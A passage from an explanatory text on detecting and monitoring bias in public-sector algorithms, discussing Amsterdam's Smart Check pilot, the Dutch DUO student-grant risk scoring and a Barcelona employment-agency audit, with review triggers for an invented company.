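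In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. It also flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at picking the right people to flag. Some of the new bias could be chance. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, for example, a gap that size would arise about one time in six without any bias. But the project manager could not say for certain that the system did not discriminate. His team wanted about another year of testing. In November 2023 the official in charge of social affairs ended the pilot instead. He later said he would have found such a biased algorithm very hard to justify.

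Elicitation could have produced some of these findings before anyone trained a model:

| Finding | Could elicitation have produced it? |
|---|---|
| The labels contained caseworkers' subjective judgments | Yes, by asking who had decided each case and how |
| Over half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people | Yes, by comparing two counts |
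| The model wrongly flagged parents more often, and the city had not checked them | Yes. An earlier scoring system that Amsterdam used had treated parenthood as a risk factor |
| Correcting for nationality might leave migrant women worse off | As a question, yes. An outside adviser, Hans de Zwart, raised it, but only data could answer it |
| The bias changed direction in the pilot | No, though a requirement could have demanded a trial that would reveal it |

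Parents are the clearest omission from the list of groups to check. Lighthouse Reports found that correcting for nationality had widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, and the city could not have noticed because parents were not on the list. A trace would not have helped either, since it covers only the sources already listed.

The reversal is a different kind of problem, because no interview or checklist would have predicted that a model biased against men would become biased against women. The team's preparation still helped. The city had said beforehand what it would measure, so a poor result gave it grounds to stop. The hardest question was whether to score applicants at all. Elicitation had brought out the Participation Council's objection to scoring them well before the pilot, but the city overruled it.

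Bias remained after the pilot ended. The city went back to the caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the process.

### A bias that surfaced only in use

Another Dutch system, much simpler than Smart Check, ran for about 11 years before anyone stopped it. From 2012, DUO, the government agency that pays student grants, used a points system to choose which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The system used three facts about each student, giving higher risk scores to those who were in vocational education, were younger or lived near their parents.

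None of the three facts is about ethnicity, but together they acted as a proxy for it. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) divided the students of 2014 into three clusters. In one, the system had classed 50% as high risk, and an estimated 41% had a non-European migration background. In another, the figures were 3% and 10%. The bias went unnoticed for more than ten years, during which the system scored over 350,000 students. In 2024 the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

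A legal table like the invented company's could have raised the suspicion at the start, because its last column lists what else a field may reveal. Confirming it was harder because DUO had no record of students' backgrounds. DUO asked the national statistics office for group totals only after people had raised concerns. A requirement to obtain those totals before launch might have exposed the problem in 2012.

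Holstege and colleagues offer a tool for cases where an organisation has no such data. It repeatedly splits people into clusters that are treated differently, then tests the differences on cases it has set aside. It needs no predefined groups, so it could draw attention to one that nobody had listed. Here, though, the clusters were based on the same three facts that determined the scores, so large differences between them were to be expected. Data from the statistics office were still needed to show the link with migration background.

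### When to reopen the work

A team that accepts an incomplete list has to decide in advance what will make it look again. For the invented company, the triggers might be these:

| Trigger | Invented example | What to examine again |
|---|---|---|
| New data | The form begins to ask for salary history | Whether the field is a proxy, and what a blank means |
| Changed model | The supplier replaces the model behind its service | Matched pairs, error rates by group and the cut-off |
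| New population | The company starts recruiting in another country | The law, the list of groups and whether past records cover the new applicants |
| Complaints | An applicant says the form rejects her foreign qualification | That step, and everyone else who could have met the same obstacle |
| Failed monitoring | A rate exceeds its limit, or nobody calculated it | The data, the model and the recruiters' decisions |

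The company does not have to repeat everything each time, because the "depends on" column in its trace shows which entries a change affects. If it moves its advertising to a different website, for instance, it has to reconsider its reason for having no requirement on advertisements.

Outcomes can also change when nobody has knowingly changed the system. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined five years of records from Barcelona's public employment agency, whose staff use a commercial platform to shortlist candidates. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no documented retraining or other deliberate correction. Overall shortlisting rates roughly halved, which alone would have reduced the gap to a little over three points, but the audit could not explain the rest of the fall.

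Monitoring one overall figure would have missed other problems at the agency. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that chance could explain. Yet for full-time jobs, staff shortlisted 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's workforce but did not appear in the records. They may have been excluded, or someone may have removed them from the dataset. Comparing rates within the records could not have revealed their absence, so the invented company should occasionally compare its applicants with the local workforce.

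Someone also has to hold the data needed for monitoring. Article 72 of the EU AI Act makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for a plan to monitor it after launch, but Galdón-Clavell points out that the organisation using the system generates much of the information needed. If the invented company buys its model, the contract should specify who calculates the rates, how often, and who must tell whom when a rate fails.

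Complaints can usefully prompt a review, but they are an unreliable way to detect bias. The student-grant system shows how long a bias can last when the organisation waits for outsiders to notice it. The company should therefore set a date for the next review even if nothing seems to have gone wrong.

At each review, the company should also correct what it has told other people. Smart Check's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, marks the system as out of use. But the text, last changed in September 2025, nearly two years after the city ended the pilot over bias, still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.
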